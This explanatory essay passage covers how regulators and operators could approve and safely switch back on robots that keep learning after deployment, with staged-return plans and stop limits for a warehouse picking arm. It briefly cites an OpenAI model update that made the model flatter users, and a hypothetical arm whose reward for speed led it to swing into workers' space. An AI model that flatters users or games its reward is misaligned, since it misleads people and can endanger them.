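The act's high-risk rules will exempt a system already on the market at their starting date unless its design later changes significantly. Under the European Union's amendment, one unit sold before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Medical devices remain under the act's direct rules, so the exemption could matter for a surgical robot that goes on sale in July 2028 and learns for ten years. If planned learning does not count as a design change, the robot could come to behave very differently without losing its exemption.

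### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device in advance. The company submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

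The FDA does not regulate warehouse robots, but the operator could write a similar plan before the two weeks begin. The plan might allow the arm to learn new ways to approach soft bags and glossy boxes, but not to increase its maximum grip force, leave its movement space or respond more slowly to a stop signal. It would also list the tests the final checkpoint must pass.

Such a plan works best for changes that somebody expected. The main purpose of an inspection is to find unexpected changes, and a plan that lists only the expected ones could encourage engineers to test only those. The operator would still need to compare the two checkpoints broadly to see whether the arm had stayed within the plan.

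### California's staged permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others in stages. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying to run a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

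The mileage is weak evidence about rare faults. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a particular fault, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one fault in 16,700 miles. At that rate, a fleet covering two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, could have about 120 such faults a week.

The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is also based on safety cases. After a change, engineers can use the safety case to see which parts of the argument the change undermines. Suppose the claim that the picking arm will not hit a hand depends on a laser scanner and a separate stop circuit. Learning changes neither, so the evidence for the claim still holds. If the claim depends on 300 test picks with the approved checkpoint, the engineers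 have to collect the evidence again.

The California DMV's mileage figures apply to the steps towards a commercial permit, and it announced none for software updates. It can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather when public safety requires it. The order keeping Waymo off freeways is one such restriction. A regulator with these powers can respond to a fault in one setting without closing the whole service, and can lift the restriction in steps.

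### Whether rechecks would end continuous learning

Robotics researchers called for audits before most of these rules were in place. Bharadhwaj (2022), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, argued that learning robots were likely to fail in increasingly subtle ways and that the field urgently needed to check its algorithms for such failures. The paper drew on AI safety research to outline a possible approach, but explicitly did not offer a concrete framework. Europe's movement limits and logs now provide some of what was missing, but engineers still have to work out how to audit a policy that has changed.

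Robot makers can object that full rechecks would make continuous learning impractical. Detecting a five-point fall in the picking arm's success rate takes more than 14 hours of attempts, while the robots in AgiBot's SOP experiments typically received new weights within seconds to tens of seconds. If every update had to pass the full test, most would be out of date before they reached a robot.

This seems right for individual updates, but it is not a good argument against testing releases. The operator can test one candidate overnight or over a weekend while the learner keeps training. In a warehouse, a delay of a few days is often tolerable, and a fixed movement limit can stay in force throughout.

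According to the European Union's explanations of its law, someone who substantially modifies one machine in a larger installation need not repeat tests on machines that the change does not affect. If the arm changes, for example, the old test results for the conveyor beside it still count. This reasoning does not work inside a single network, because training on soft bags can alter how the arm holds glass, and engineers cannot tell whether it has until they test the arm with glass. A separate safety network, like the one Corsi and colleagues verified, is easier to exempt from retesting because the robot's learning does not change it.

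### Criteria for switching a robot back on

None of these laws contains a complete list of conditions for reactivation. The criteria below combine legal requirements with lessons from the cases in earlier sections.

The operator needs a saved checkpoint that works. European Union rules require that a learning machine can be corrected at all times so that it stays safe, and restoring an approved version is the most obvious way to do this. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made its model flatter users because it still had the previous version. A robot's checkpoint has to include its scaling data, settings and stored memories. Engineers should practise restoring the checkpoint before the test period, since one that nobody has loaded may be incomplete.

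Any fault needs an explained cause, and the explanation should pass a test. NASA's engineers tested theirs by changing the F-15's weights one at a time in a model. For the arm, an explanation is only plausible until the engineers show that the fault disappears when they remove the supposed cause and returns when they restore it.

Tests should cover old skills as well as the changed behaviour. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared in an older, unaltered feature after an update to the predictions it used. Vision-language-action models that trained on new simulated tasks without old data lost most of their earlier skills. European manufacturers must supply test procedures for safety functions where appropriate, but these will probably cover the scanner and the stop button, not the arm's grip on a bottle, so the operator has to design the remaining tests.

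Some limits must be outside the network, where learning cannot change them. Examples are the movement space in European law and NASA's floating limiter. Engineers should confirm with a checksum that the limiting software is unchanged, then send it a forbidden command to test whether it still works. These limits protect people from the worst movements but do little to protect the cartons.

The robot should return to service in stages, as under California's permit rules and in Waymo's return to freeways. Each stage is useful only if it includes the conditions that caused the trouble. For example, a supervised week without glass bottles would provide little evidence about a fault in handling glass.

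The operator should set the stopping conditions before reactivating the robot. European manufacturers have to set the limits of safety functions during the risk assessment, before the machine goes on sale. Performance limits should also be set in advance, because people find reasons to excuse a bad result once they want the machine back. OpenAI had good test scores when it overruled its uneasy testers. California requires driverless car companies to report events including system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. The operator could count the equivalents for the arm, which would be control faults, stalls and emergency stops.

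A plan for the picking arm might look like this, with figures chosen only as an illustration:

| Stage | Conditions | Length | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test bay | Nobody within reach | 300 picks | Any serious failure |
| Supervised work | An attendant with a stop button | 1,000 cartons | Any serious failure, or more than 65 failures of any kind |
| Normal work | Learning off, automatic monitoring on | 14 days at 1,000 cartons a day | Any serious failure, or more than 70 failures in a day |

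An arm with its old failure rate of 5% would average 50 failures in 1,000 cartons, with a typical variation of about seven. It would exceed the limit of 65 only once or twice in 100 trials. If the true failure rate had risen to 7%, the limit would stop the arm about 70% of the time, and if it had risen to 10%, almost always. The daily limit in the last stage is higher, at 70, because the operator applies it 14 times. With a daily limit of 65, a healthy arm would have nearly a 20% chance of at least one false stop during the two weeks, compared with about 3% at 70.

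### The picking arm under three findings

If the inspectors detect no difference between the two checkpoints apart from the weights, the operator can let the new one start the staged return, provided the tests were large enough to rule out an unacceptable fall in the success rate. But there is little evidence that the arm has improved. Reliably detecting a true improvement from 95% to 97% would take about 1,500 attempts per version, so a smaller test could easily miss it.

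The value of keeping the new checkpoint depends on how good the inspection was. In a hypothetical case, learning prevents 20 failed picks a day at €5 each, saving €100, while a hidden harmful change would cost €2,000 a day in crushed goods. If a weak inspection leaves a 7% chance of such a change, the expected loss is €140 a day and the old checkpoint is the better choice. If a strong inspection reduces the chance to 1%, the expected loss is €20 a day and the new checkpoint is better. This calculation applies only to damaged cartons. The operator should not use it to weigh injury to a packer's hand against faster work, and the limits outside the network have to protect the packer whichever checkpoint is running.

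An explained difference may be good or bad. If the arm now drops fewer soft bags, and the engineers can show that this is because it approaches them from the side, the operator can keep the new approach after testing the old skills. If the engineers find that the arm swings wide over the packers' space because training rewarded speed regardless of where the carton travelled, they could correct the reward, retrain the arm and tighten the movement limit.

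The retrained arm would be a third version, which nobody has inspected. It needs its own tests, including a comparison with the approved checkpoint, because the repair may have changed something else. The operator also has to check whether any new protection makes the change a substantial modification under the law. Until the repaired version passes, the approved checkpoint can do the work, provided it does not also swing wide.

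An unexplained difference calls for more caution, but if engineers had to explain every difference, no learning robot could be switched back on, because millions of weights change. Many internal differences will have no visible effect, so it is reasonable to base the decision on whether a difference changes what the arm does. If a layer's activations have shifted but the commanded movements on logged images have barely changed, the inspector can record the shift and extend the tests. If the arm now drops soft bags a quarter of the time and nobody knows why, the new checkpoint should stay out of service.

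In that case, the operator should restore the approved checkpoint and test the arm on the same bags. If the arm handles them well, it can return to work with learning switched off, since the same data and training method could reproduce the fault. If it still drops them, the cause may be a worn gripper, a new kind of bag or a weakness that was there from the start. Restoring the old weights would not fix any of these, so the arm should stay off that task until someone finds the cause.

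### What a restored checkpoint loses

Restoring the approved checkpoint has drawbacks. Learning on the job greatly improved one model in the SOP experiments, and restoring the earlier version would lose that gain. The warehouse may also have changed during the two weeks. If staff have learned to place cartons where the new version can easily reach them, the old version may no longer achieve the 95% in its approval file.

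Stored memories need separate treatment. A map from before the test period could send the arm's requests to shelves that staff have since moved, so it makes sense to keep the current map and restore only the weights and their scaling data. That combination differs slightly from anything the safety team approved. A short test should be enough if the map contains only locations, but a memory stored as the network's internal values may not work with the older weights at all.

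Restoring the weights does not require deleting the episodes, so the operator can often recover much of the learning later. Engineers can train the approved checkpoint on the episodes again, leaving out the suspect ones and mixing in more old data. They should also keep the rejected checkpoint, clearly labelled and off the robot, because an unexplained fault is much harder to investigate without it.
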